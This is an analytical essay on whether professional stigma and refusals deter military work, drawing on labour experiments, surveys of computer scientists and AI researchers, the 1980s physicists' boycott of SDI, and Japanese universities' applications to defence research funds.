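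The second experiment gives some idea of how much the absence of scrupulous workers increases harm. Across the gun job and its mirror image, scrupulous workers paid for the better outcome in 40% of cases, compared with 16% for workers who had lied in the die game. If those rates held for the gun job alone, replacing a scrupulous worker with an unscrupulous one would increase the average harm per job by about 9%. The increase is small partly because even the most conscientious worker could prevent only a third of the harm, whereas an engineer who can delay a system or report its faults has more discretion.

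In an earlier version of the paper, circulated in 2022, Schneider and colleagues derive two further consequences from their model. When more people care about avoiding immoral work, the wage for that work rises, and the people who care least are better off. A bad reputation may also sustain itself. If the public wrongly believes that an industry is corrupt, scrupulous people avoid it, leaving it with a workforce more likely to behave corruptly.

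None of this quite tests stigma, because participants risked little disapproval from people they knew. After each round, they saw photographs of the workers in their market and who had taken the jobs, but the researchers estimate that a participant had only about a 5% chance of knowing anyone else in the market. Every version of the experiment included the photographs, so nobody can tell how much difference they made. The premium may come almost entirely from private conscience. If so, real stigma could add to it, since an engineer's colleagues know where she works.

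### Reading a code of ethics

A professional code might change decisions with less effort than public shaming. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether a code changes decisions among 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a random half that the company's culture rested on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, and gave them a short version and a link to the full text. They told the other half only that the company had strong ethical standards.

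Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". One scenario resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. In another, a developer could download company data onto a personal hard drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Among the professionals, 10% of those with the code and 11% of those without it chose the hard drive.

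McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result barely changed when they excluded students who had not spent time with the code. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), the researchers' university, that having a robust code was still admirable, but that the profession now had to ask what else would promote ethical behaviour.

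The study is too small to show that the code has no effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a test on a single scenario would reliably detect only a gap of about 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for 11 scenarios raises that threshold. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it, and this difference was not statistically significant. The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment measures what the text of the code adds to a general appeal to behave well. That effect is presumably smaller than the code's effect on someone who had heard no such appeal.

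Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. One of those two was Cleek and Leonard's 1998 study of business students, and McNamara's team adapted its design for software. Simply reading the ACM code now seems unlikely to have a large effect, but it could still have a modest one.

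The result is also hard to apply to weapons work. The scenarios came from an online forum for programmers and covered matters such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers, and participants only said what they would do. A developer filling in a questionnaire alone faces no pressure from a manager. In a real dispute, she might also cite the professional code to justify a refusal she had already decided on, which this experiment could not detect.

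One incidental finding suggests that a scandal's notoriety may influence developers more than rules do. When the researchers asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them was willing to write the cheating software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more likely to be willing. The researchers suggest teaching developers to connect their decisions with infamous cases. But the study didn't randomly assign who knew about the scandal, and students who follow the news may be more careful for other reasons.

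### Correcting a false belief about peers

Pluralistic ignorance can also keep people following a practice that most of them privately reject, and telling them what their peers really think might change what they do. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, tested this in Saudi Arabia, where few women worked outside the home and husbands commonly had the final say on whether their wives did.

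The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. On average, the men guessed that 63% of their group would agree, and nearly three-quarters guessed too low, although a typical participant knew about half the people in the room. A lack of discussion may explain the error. In a separate national survey, men who rarely discussed the subject with friends and relatives badly misjudged others' views, while those who discussed it often were nearly right.

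A random half of the men then saw how their group had actually answered. Everyone chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who did not see the answers, 23.5% chose the service, compared with 32.0% of those who did. Among men who had guessed too low, the rate rose from 21.4% to 33.5%. Among those who had guessed too high, it fell slightly, from 30.9% to 28.2%, which could easily be chance. This pattern fits the theory, though the difference in how the two groups responded to the information was not statistically significant.

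Bursztyn and colleagues telephoned the men three to five months later and analysed 381 cases. Among men who had seen the information, 16.2% had wives who had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the others. The shares whose wives had interviewed for one were 5.8% and 1.1%. Wives' employment outside the home was also higher, at 9.4% compared with 7.4%, but the study was too small to distinguish that difference from no effect. The men who had received the information still had a more favourable impression of their neighbours' views.

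The researchers also worked with a survey company that was recruiting about 300 women for a one-day interviewing job. The women could telephone people from home or earn 20% more by interviewing them in shopping malls. Only 18% of the comparison group chose the malls. Telling women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home raised that share by 15 percentage points. It also raised the share who turned up for the mall job from 15% to about 26%.

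*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduces the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but finds markedly different patterns on questions about how that work affects families. People can evidently misjudge what their peers think of a general principle and have quite different misperceptions of what they think about its consequences. Similarly, an engineer might misjudge whether colleagues object to autonomous weapons without misjudging their views on military logistics software.

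The effect of telling engineers what their colleagues think of weapons work depends on whether they underestimate or overestimate opposition to it. Suppose that 70% of a company's engineers privately object but believe that only 40% do. Publishing an anonymous poll would show potential refusers that more colleagues share their view than they thought. If only 30% object and people believe that 50% do, the same poll would make weapons work look more respectable. Computer science students do misjudge their peers, so there may be a misperception to correct, but an organiser should find out whether people underestimate or overestimate opposition before publishing anything.

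Participants in the Saudi experiments also had a financial reason to act once the information removed an obstacle. The women who chose the malls earned more, and a wife's job adds to household income. An engineer who refuses a weapons job usually loses financially. Learning that most colleagues would approve might be worth a few thousand dollars a year to her, but it is unlikely to make up for a lost career. The largest effect would probably be on actions that put little at risk, such as signing a petition or asking for a transfer.

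### The employer's side of the experiment

All these experiments measure individual choices. Random assignment makes them strong evidence that people, at least students in Zurich, ask for more pay to do immoral work, and that news about peers can change whether people look for work. They provide much less evidence about how employers respond, because the researchers either set the employer's response in advance or left it out.

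In the first labour market, Schneider and colleagues programmed the employers to stop hiring once the wage exceeded a set limit, so refusals reduced the amount of work done. In the second, they fixed the number of jobs and supplied replacements, so refusals raised the wage without reducing the amount of work done. In both, the scrupulous participants offered to do the immoral work less often than the others. The difference in output came from the rules for the employers, and a laboratory experiment cannot show which rules better describe a particular weapons programme.

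Real employers, unlike these simulated ones, can also automate the work, move it to another country or conceal its purpose, and a government can change suppliers. To measure those responses experimentally, a researcher would have to take dozens of comparable companies and provoke a staff revolt at a random half of them. Only a handful of companies supply the most capable AI models, and their employees talk to one another, so a revolt at one company would soon affect the others.

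## Surveys of what technologists say they would refuse

The students in Zurich chose between invented jobs. Researchers have mostly estimated how many trained technologists would turn down real military work by asking them. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) also compared people's answers with the companies they had applied to.

Researchers surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, of whom 90 were in their final year or had graduated. Participants first ranked what mattered to them in a job and said which of several large technology companies they had applied to. The researchers then asked how they felt about their labour serving military purposes, and about four other issues, such as invasion of privacy. If someone expressed concern about an issue and had applied to a company involved in it, the researchers described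 what the company had done and asked whether this changed the person's opinion of applying.

Across all respondents, pay ranked first of the six listed considerations, with an average rank of 2.31, where 1 is the most important. Ethical concerns ranked last, at 5.01, behind professional development, work-life balance, location and workplace culture. Among final-year students and graduates alone, pay averaged 2.47 and ethical concerns 5.09. We can't infer from a low rank how many jobs people would refuse, because someone can care most about pay when comparing ordinary employers and still turn down a missile manufacturer at any salary it is likely to offer.

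The question about military work is more informative because everyone who answered it committed to a particular refusal. The results cover those 80 final-year students and graduates.

| Answer | What the person would refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | Nothing | 47.5% |
| Slight concern | Teams that directly supply military contracts | 22.5% |
| Concern | Teams that may supply them even indirectly | 17.5% |
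| Strong concern | Any company that supplies them | 12.5% |

The table shows that 48% had no concern and only 30% were concerned or strongly concerned, but also that just over half said they would not apply to a team working directly on a military contract. If the same share refused in the earlier example, the project would still have 475 candidates for its 50 posts in the pool of 1,000 specialists, but in the pool of 60 it would have about 28 and be 22 short. The employer as a whole has less to worry about, since seven in eight would still work for it in some role.

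About 65% of all participants had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. The researchers pointed out to some participants that their applications conflicted with their concerns, and 55% of this group said they were now less likely to apply. That figure combines all five issues. Only 12 of the final-year students and graduates answered the follow-up on military work, and half of them hadn't known about any of the contracts the researchers described.

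The 55% figure also overstates the participants' inconsistency. The researchers counted a conflict whenever someone with even a slight concern about military work had applied to Alphabet, Amazon or Microsoft. But people with a slight concern had said they would apply to other teams at such companies, so a student who wants to work on Google's maps and not on its defence contracts is acting consistently. Only the strongly concerned, ten people in the smaller group, had ruled out the whole company.

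### Reasons for applying anyway

Many participants blamed the job market. One Canadian would be "so grateful to have any type of computing science job", and unemployment among Canadians aged 15 to 24 had reached 14.5%. Canadians tended to describe desperation, while Americans more often mentioned pay and career progression. One American wanted higher pay for contested work, saying their application was "contingent on how much they are willing to buy my morals from me". Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia warn that early-career researchers have less freedom to act than tenured professors, and that international students may face additional risks. If the job market is the main obstacle, refusals should become more common when graduates have several offers.

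Participants also commonly argued that if they refused the work, someone else would do it. One claimed that a company would otherwise hire a cheaper worker from India, who would produce much worse results. If that is true, refusing does make a difference, because the work would be done less well.

Among people who said the information would not change their decision, about a fifth thought prestige and salary outweighed their concerns. Similar numbers wanted to know more about their own role, or thought it impossible to avoid companies that did such things. On military work, people said their decision depended on what their team would be doing. One wrote that a company's cloud services for the military would not stop them from applying but would count when they decided whether to accept a job. This fits the Swiss finding that people mainly want to avoid doing the harmful work themselves.

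Other participants saw no need to justify military work. One wrote, "It would be an honor to serve my country", and Americans expressed this view more often than Canadians did.

The final-year students and graduates were less concerned about military use than about any of the other four issues. Some 48% had no concern about it, compared with between 17% and 26% for each of the others. Abdalla and colleagues suggest that teaching may be part of the reason. An earlier review of university courses in technology ethics found that just over half covered privacy and surveillance but none covered military applications, which leaves little chance for a professional norm against weapons work to spread through teaching.

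### Researchers and professionals in 2019 and 2020

Two older surveys covered people further along in their careers. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They conducted the survey in autumn 2019, about a year after Google decided to leave Project Maven. They asked how strongly participants would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on particular military applications, from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

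Average support was −1.3 for work on lethal autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 0.5 for military logistics. Among respondents, 58% strongly opposed work on the weapons, compared with 6% for logistics. A pledge against autonomous weapons could therefore have attracted most of the field in 2019, but extending it to all military AI would have lost many of those signatures.

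Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Of these opponents, 75% said they would avoid the project, 42% (31% of all the researchers) said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. A quarter of all the researchers said they would speak out publicly.

CSET, the technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found much less hostility when it surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies for *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020). Of these, 38% felt positive about AI projects funded by the Defense Department, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter felt negative. Only 7% felt extremely negative.

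Aiken and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five imaginary contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle. These groups contained only 21 and 19 people respectively, so the true figure for the headsets could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 64%. The most popular forms of protest were avoiding the project and complaining to a superior, while the least popular were resigning, speaking out in public and joining a public protest.

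The two surveys conflict less than they seem to, because the same engineer could willingly predict hurricanes for the Pentagon and threaten to resign over a weapon that chooses its own targets. RAND, an American research organisation, found both attitudes when it surveyed software engineers in 2021. According to CSET, most were comfortable with a wide variety of military uses of AI, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

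More recent surveys cover different questions or different groups. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, but it covers the risks and benefits they saw in AI, not the jobs they would refuse. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) draws on a January 2026 survey about military AI of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. No recent survey seems to repeat the questions of 2019 and 2020, so nobody can say whether professionals have become more or less willing to do military work since the large AI companies accepted the Pentagon's terms.

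### Guessing what colleagues think

Pluralistic ignorance, the misjudgement of peers that the Saudi researchers corrected, affects stigma because people respond to the disapproval they expect. If most of an engineer's colleagues would think less of her for taking a missile job, but she guesses that few would, she feels little pressure to refuse. The colleagues who disapprove also think they are in a small minority, so they keep quiet, which seems to confirm her guess. Disapproval can therefore be widespread in a profession while creating almost no stigma. If people instead overestimate disapproval, stigma can keep deterring them after most of their colleagues have stopped caring.

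Abdalla and colleagues conclude that computer science students underestimate their peers' concern about military use of their labour. Of the final-year students and graduates in the study, 30% were concerned or strongly concerned, but as the researchers interpret the responses, participants estimated that only 17% of the field shared this concern. The difference was statistically significant.

However, the result doesn't establish that students misjudge each other's views on military work, because the researchers didn't ask participants to estimate a percentage. Participants chose the statement that best described the views of "most job-seeking CS graduates", and 17% chose one of the two more concerned statements. If 30 of 100 students were concerned and everyone knew this, all 100 would correctly answer that most were not concerned. The survey would then show 30% for people's own views and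 0% for the field, a bigger difference than the real one, although nobody had made a mistake.

The evidence on environmental harm is better. 37% of students thought that most graduates had no concern about working for a company that harms the environment, but only 21% had none themselves, and slight concern was the most common answer. So some students underestimate their peers' concern, and they may do so on military work as well. The Saudi researchers avoided the problem by asking each man how many people in the room would agree, and a survey of engineers could easily do the same.

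Abdalla and colleagues offer two explanations for why students might think their peers care less than they do. Scientists and engineers often regard political advocacy as unprofessional, so people who object may fear that speaking up will hurt their careers. One student who worked on the study asked not to be named for this reason. Students also judge their peers by what they do. If most people who have doubts apply to the large companies anyway, their classmates see the applications but not the doubts, and may think the doubts are rarer than they are.

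Aiken and colleagues' results suggest that American professionals expected little stigma in 2020. When participants chose from a list of personal downsides to Defense Department work, few picked negative reactions from peers. The most common choice was discomfort with how the department might use the work. Participants also tended to say that their colleagues agreed with one another about the implications of their work. Since the sample as a whole was divided, either like-minded people work together or some participants were wrong about their colleagues.

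### Who answers the survey

The survey response rates were 17% for Zhang and colleagues, 4% for Aiken and colleagues, and 1.1% for RAND. Abdalla and colleagues recruited through university departments, professors and Reddit forums, so nobody knows how many people saw the invitation.

A low response rate skews a survey's results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't, but the error can then be large. Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers, and 31% of those who replied said they would resign or threaten to. The share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of those who didn't reply would do so, to about 88%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule them out.

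It is hard to guess in which direction self-selection skews the results. RAND's invitation said that the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had funded the study. Some opponents of the military would have deleted the email, and others would have welcomed the chance to complain. Aiken and colleagues tried removing references to national security from their invitation, which made no discernible difference to the response rate. Their participants resembled the target group in location and size of employer, but the researchers could not check whether the two groups held similar opinions. Abdalla and colleagues told students that the survey would help teachers understand their job preferences, so that it wouldn't attract only people who care about ethics. They still expect people who fill in surveys without payment to be more socially engaged than average, which would mean that students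 are less concerned than the figures suggest.

### From saying to doing

The surveys probably exaggerate how many people would leave, because respondents can say they would resign without giving up their jobs. Zhang and colleagues also combined resigning with threatening to resign, although people give up much less by making a threat.

The record at Google is consistent with this. If 31% of those who signed the 2018 letter against Project Maven had resigned, the company would have lost more than 900 people, not several. But this comparison is unfair to the signatories, because most researchers would probably find analysing drone footage less objectionable than building an autonomous weapon. Google also gave way within months, and people who threaten to resign have no reason to do it once they get what they asked for.

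That second excuse doesn't apply to 2026, when the companies kept their Pentagon agreements. Fortune (2026) reports that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal, and Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, profiles the research engineer Sofia Liguori. Public resignations have been far rarer than signatures, but they undercount refusals, because many people who leave don't publicly say why, and others ask for a transfer or never apply.

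Some people who would refuse military work never get the opportunity because they don't know who is paying for it. Only 17% of the professionals Aiken and colleagues surveyed said they always knew who was funding their projects. Some participants said that concerns about the Defense Department had already affected where they worked or which projects they took. They may have misremembered or presented themselves favorably, but they were describing decisions they believed they had made rather than predicting what they would do.

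A better study would ask students about military work before they graduate and check a few years later who employs them. The survey by Abdalla and colleagues comes closest, but it was designed to find people who had applied despite their concerns and ask them why. The researchers did not ask the 30% of final-year students and graduates who had applied to none of the five companies why they hadn't, and that group would include any student who had stayed away because of military contracts.

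## Refusing military research money: American physicists and Japanese universities

A professor who turns down a military grant keeps her salary and her post, so she loses much less by refusing than an engineer whose employer has taken a weapons contract. If stigma can work anywhere, it should work among academics. Their behaviour also provides better evidence than survey answers, because funding agencies count applications. American physicists tried in the 1980s to make it unacceptable to take money from one military programme, and Japanese scientists have tried since 1950 to keep military research out of universities.

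### The pledge against Star Wars

President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was a programme to research ways to shoot down nuclear missiles. In 1984 its managers opened an office to bring universities and small businesses into basic research, and in spring 1985 the office began recruiting academics. It received about 3,000 inquiries and called the response "immediate and overwhelming" in a briefing document.

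That claim helped provoke a boycott. At Cornell University, the postdoctoral researcher David Wright and the graduate student Lisbeth Gronlund had started a campaign against SDI grants in May 1985. In mid-June they began circulating a petition among the faculty, according to the July issue of Physics Today. The physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman started another at the University of Illinois, and organisers later merged the campus petitions into one.

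In the national version of the pledge, which APS (the American Physical Society) reproduces, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They called the programme ill conceived and dangerous, and feared that well-known universities would lend it their names while its managers were seeking support in Congress. They hoped the pledge would help persuade the public and Congress to reject the programme.

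By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physicists on the Illinois faculty had signed, Physics Today reported that November. By 13 May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed nationwide, and the organisers counted majorities in 59 physics research departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, a web page about a parallel petition among computer scientists, quotes an October 1986 newspaper report that nearly 60% of the combined faculty of 20 top-ranked physics departments had signed.

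The signers included Steven Weinberg, a theorist of elementary particles, and the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, neither of whom seems likely to have wanted money for missile defence. For people like them, signing the pledge expressed an opinion but meant giving up very little.

A telephone poll of 549 physicists, drawn at random from the American Physical Society's directory, gives a better picture of what the profession thought. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against space weapons, paid for the poll. The physicists considered SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29% and opposed deploying it by 62% to 23%. But they favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%, and this was the kind of work the programme sought from universities. More of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber.

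So the pledge reflected most physicists' objection to one programme rather than a general norm against weapons research. Most AI researchers in 2019 similarly objected to autonomous weapons but not to military logistics. A physicist who saw nothing wrong with the laboratory work might still have signed because she expected Congress to treat every grant application as support for the programme.

The campaign seems to have made SDI embarrassing to defend. Kogut told Physics Today in 1985 that he didn't expect a counter-petition, since few physicists would be eager to argue for space-based defences in public, even if they were interested in SDI-funded projects. A group supporting the programme did appear the following year, with around 90 members, about half of them physicists. If Kogut was right, stigma affected what physicists said more than what they were willing to work on.

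### Who did the work instead

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of SDI, said in 1986 that only a small percentage of people in the technical and engineering communities had signed the boycott pledge, and that very little SDI research was basic research. He had an obvious reason to play down the boycott, but evidence from Cornell supports him. The director of its electrical engineering department estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts. Those most likely to take part worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. If a project can hire the few particle-beam specialists it needs, it loses nothing when theorists sign a pledge.

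SDI could also use government and industrial laboratories. About a dozen scientists, including Pierre Hohenberg of AT&T Bell Laboratories, sponsored a letter for staff there. It asked Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research but did not commit anyone to refuse the money. Laboratory employees seldom chose who funded their work, so for some of them a pledge to refuse would have meant promising to resign. People with very similar opinions thus made a weaker commitment where refusal would have been harder for them.

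SDI money reached laboratories that did not specialise in weapons. Brookhaven National Laboratory started two SDI projects worth $15.5 million in total. Alex DeVolpi, a physicist at Argonne National Laboratory, said that funding there for SDI and arms-control research grew while support for energy and environmental programmes declined. Physics Today observed in June 1986 that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research even as more physicists signed petitions.

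The pledge may still have affected staffing, because SDI might have attracted more or better proposals without it. The 3,000 inquiries don't rule this out, since people who inquired didn't have to apply. But the programme office needed only enough good proposals to spend its budget, and with so much initial interest it could probably have found them even if a lot of physicists refused to apply.

Congress kept funding SDI for the rest of the decade, though it repeatedly gave Reagan less than he requested. The Clinton administration renamed and reorganised the programme in 1993. The physicists may have contributed to the cuts by giving sceptical politicians experts to cite. But budget deficits, the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the end of the Cold War also gave politicians reasons to spend less, so it is hard to say how much of the cuts was due to the pledge. Public opinion barely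 changed in the campaign's first months. In January 1985, 62% of Americans said in a CBS News/New York Times poll that a Star Wars system could work, and 58% still said so in November.

The pledge's clearest achievement was to stop officials from presenting scientists as united behind the programme. It may also have put signers' other grants at risk. Donald Hicks, an under secretary of defense, told senators that he was not "particularly interested" in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, "even for basic research". Robert Park of the American Physical Society said the Pentagon controlled 73% of federal research and development spending. A physicist who had refused only SDI money could therefore worry about losing much more funding.

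### Academic freedom

Some people who disliked SDI also disliked the boycott. Jack Ruina, an MIT professor, was deeply concerned about the programme's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged extreme caution about pressing colleagues over what research to do and whose money to accept. Academics depend on each other's judgement, which he thought healthy as long as they judged the quality of the work. If they also judge which causes are just, a researcher may choose projects to suit her colleagues' politics. Ruina thought even informal pressure of this kind would damage universities.

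Ruina's objection applies to any stigma among academics, because the colleagues who disapprove also referee papers, award grants and vote on promotions. A boycott that did not affect anyone's career prospects would satisfy him but would probably deter few people.

The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued in 1985 that taking SDI money could not be politically neutral, because "no set of disclaimers" could cancel the scientific endorsement that every application would convey to Congress. MIT tried to stay neutral by accepting SDI research as part of its tradition of letting professors choose their own projects, while declaring that this implied no institutional position. Cornell required proposals to state that sponsors could not use the university's name in publicity. If Mermin was right, such disclaimers could not keep a university that allowed the research from helping the programme.

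Mermin's argument gives a professor a good reason not to apply, and perhaps to ask colleagues not to. It doesn't justify penalising colleagues who apply anyway, and such penalties were Ruina's main worry. The pledge bound only those who signed it. Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but gave up the idea. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, believed they had come to see a ban as a dangerous precedent, and he saw no real threat to colleagues who wanted SDI work.

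Sheldon Glashow, a Harvard physicist, thought the idea of a foolproof missile defence offended physicists' scientific judgement more than their moral sensibilities. If so, some of their disapproval was the ordinary peer review that Ruina accepted, since reviewers are supposed to ask whether a project can succeed. But a physicist could use SDI money to do sound research on lasers without believing that a foolproof defence was possible. If colleagues thought less of her research because of who funded it, they would be doing what Ruina feared.

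Members of the American Mathematical Society later took a collective position without restricting individuals. Shulman reports in *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* that about 7,000 of them voted on a set of resolutions, nearly twice as many as usually voted for the society's officers. The first, which 57% supported, declared that the society would not support Star Wars and that its representatives would not seek Star Wars funding. Members also agreed, by two to one, that military funding "may skew and ultimately injure mathematics". Any member could still apply for an SDI grant in her own name, so the vote was less open to Ruina's objection than a campus ban would have been, but it also did little to hinder the programme.

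### Japan's declarations and the defence ministry's fund

Japanese scientists adopted a much broader norm. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, was founded in 1949 and promised in 1950 never to engage in research for war. In 1967 it made a similar promise about research for military purposes. Its *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) traced both promises to remorse for scientists' cooperation with Japan's war effort and to fear that it could happen again.

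The Council issued the 2017 statement in response to a fund the defence ministry had started in 2015 for basic research with possible military uses. It affirmed its earlier statements, objected that ministry officials supervised the research, and called for more civilian funding. It didn't ban applications, but it asked every university to review, on technical and ethical grounds, proposals that might serve military purposes. Unlike a professional body whose code has penalties, the Council has no power to punish a university that ignores its statement.

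Universities, however, can stop their staff from applying. Applicants need their employer's consent, according to *令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), a guide from the ministry's procurement agency, the Acquisition, Technology and Logistics Agency. A Japanese university that accepts the Council's view can therefore block applications even from researchers who disagree with it, whereas the American pledge bound only those who signed it.

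The agency promises that outside experts choose the projects, that usefulness for military equipment is not a criterion, and that researchers can publish their results. Its own scientists act as advisers but may not change a project against the researcher's will. The Council feared interference from the ministry, so academic freedom became an argument against military funding in Japan. In America, Ruina had instead feared interference from colleagues.

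The agency publishes figures on applications by type of institution up to 2025. The 2026 figures come from the Kyodo news agency, as relayed by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026).

| Year | Budget (¥ billion) | University applications | Other applications | Universities' share | University-led projects selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 51 | 53% | 4 |
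| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 21 | 52% | 5 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 82 | 21% | 0 |
| 2018 | 10.1 | 12 | 61 | 16% | 3 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 92 | 9% | 3 |
| 2020 | 9.5 | 9 | 111 | 8% | 2 |
| 2021 | 10.1 | 12 | 79 | 13% | 5 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 91 | 11% | 1 |
| 2023 | 11.2 | 23 | 96 | 19% | 5 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 159 | 22% | 8 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 217 | 36% | 20 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 | 269 | 52% | 30 |

### Did the Council cause the fall?

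The astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi suggested in 2019 that the Council's opposition might explain why university applications were falling. Japan Press (2019), which reported his view, counted eight applications that year, one fewer than the agency did.

Most of the fall in university applications from 58 came in 2016, before the Council issued its new statement. Public research institutes also halved their applications that year, and companies cut theirs by about two-thirds. Since the Council's norm was aimed mainly at universities, something else probably caused most of the 2016 drop. One possible cause is the low success rate in 2015, when the fund had very little money to give and selected only 9 of 109 proposals.

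The 2017 figures are better evidence for the norm. University applications fell by only one, to 22, but the budget had grown eighteenfold and applications from everyone else roughly quadrupled. If university applications had grown as much as those from public institutes, there would have been about 56. Univ Journal attributes the decline to the Council's statement, but it also reports that the agency introduced large grants that year for research needing big tests and several institutions. Such grants suit companies and Japan's space agency better than a typical university department, so universities might have lagged even without the statement.

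The failure of all 22 university proposals in 2017 may also have discouraged universities, but it doesn't explain the following years very well. In 2021 the fund selected 5 of 12 university proposals (42%), compared with 18 of 79 from other applicants (23%). Those odds should have attracted a department that cared only about money and its chances of getting it, yet universities submitted only 11 proposals in 2022. The numbers are small, and the few universities that applied may have been unusually strong candidates. Still, reluctance among researchers or their universities seems the most likely reason applications stayed low for so long.

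Other institutions acted directly on the Council's norm. Japan Press reported that Hokkaido University withdrew from the grant programme in 2018, and that the astronomy community resolved in 2019 to refrain from military-related research. The norm therefore probably didn't cause most of the original fall in applications, but it helped keep them low for about five years.

The universities' absence hardly affected the ministry's fund. Its budget stayed at about ¥10 billion a year, and the number of new projects rose from 14 in 2017 to 24 in 2022, because companies and public institutes took places that universities might have filled. Ikeuchi thought public institutes were less sensitive to criticism and more likely to feel that state-funded researchers should do what the government wanted. Some of these replacements may have been worse at basic research than the universities. Any effect on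 Japan's weapons would be very hard to detect, since basic research can take decades to reach military equipment.

University participation was also higher than the table shows, because the agency counts only the institution that leads a project. In 2017 universities led none of the selected projects, but four took part as partners. The agency publishes the project leader's name and employer but lets partner institutions stay unnamed. A university could therefore take the money with less risk of criticism by joining another institution's project.

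### Why applications came back

University applications rose more than twenty-sixfold between 2022 and 2026, from 11 to 291. Other applications only tripled and the budget grew by 28%, so neither the fund's growing general popularity nor its larger budget can explain most of the change. Universities now make up about the same share of applicants as in 2015.

People most often explain the universities' applications by their need for money. *威逼利诱本国大学研究军事技术，日方意欲何为？* (Diao 2026), a Chinese state news report, cites an estimate from the Japanese newspaper Asahi that the real value of universities' state funding has at least halved in ten years, after accounting for the weak yen and higher material costs. But universities were already under financial pressure in 2019, when almost none of them applied. That pressure explains why they wanted the money better than why they began applying when they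 did.

The ministry also made its money easier to accept. In 2025 it began offering subsidies alongside its research contracts. Researchers who receive a subsidy keep ownership of their patents, although they may have to license them to the state. In 2026 the ministry invited proposals on medicine, including emergency care, infectious disease and post-traumatic stress. Medicine immediately became the largest category, with 11 of the 47 selected projects. Many researchers who would refuse to work on a missile presumably don't object to treating wounds, so part of the increase may have come from the ministry funding work that the norm had never strongly condemned. Even if universities led all 11 medical projects, they still won 19 others, almost as many as their total for 2025. Applications had also quadrupled by 2024, before either change.

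Applications began to recover soon after two events in 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine, and the Council, according to Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University, began taking a more balanced position on research with both civilian and military uses. Matsuoka made the comment to the South China Morning Post, and Mulko (2026) relays it in *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, written for a Russian state broadcaster. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) names geopolitical instability and financial pressure as reasons for the softening of universities' anti-war stance. Because the two events came so close together, their effects can't be separated in the application figures.

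The government had meanwhile been in open conflict with the Council. In 2020 Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of the Council's nominees for membership, and a 2025 law required the Council to leave the government and become a special corporation in October 2026. University applications stayed at 12 and 11 in the two years after Suga's refusal, so the refusal had no quick effect. The reorganisation can't have directly produced the record number of applications in 2026, because that year's deadline was in May, before the change took effect. The long dispute may still have made the Council more cautious about opposing the ministry.

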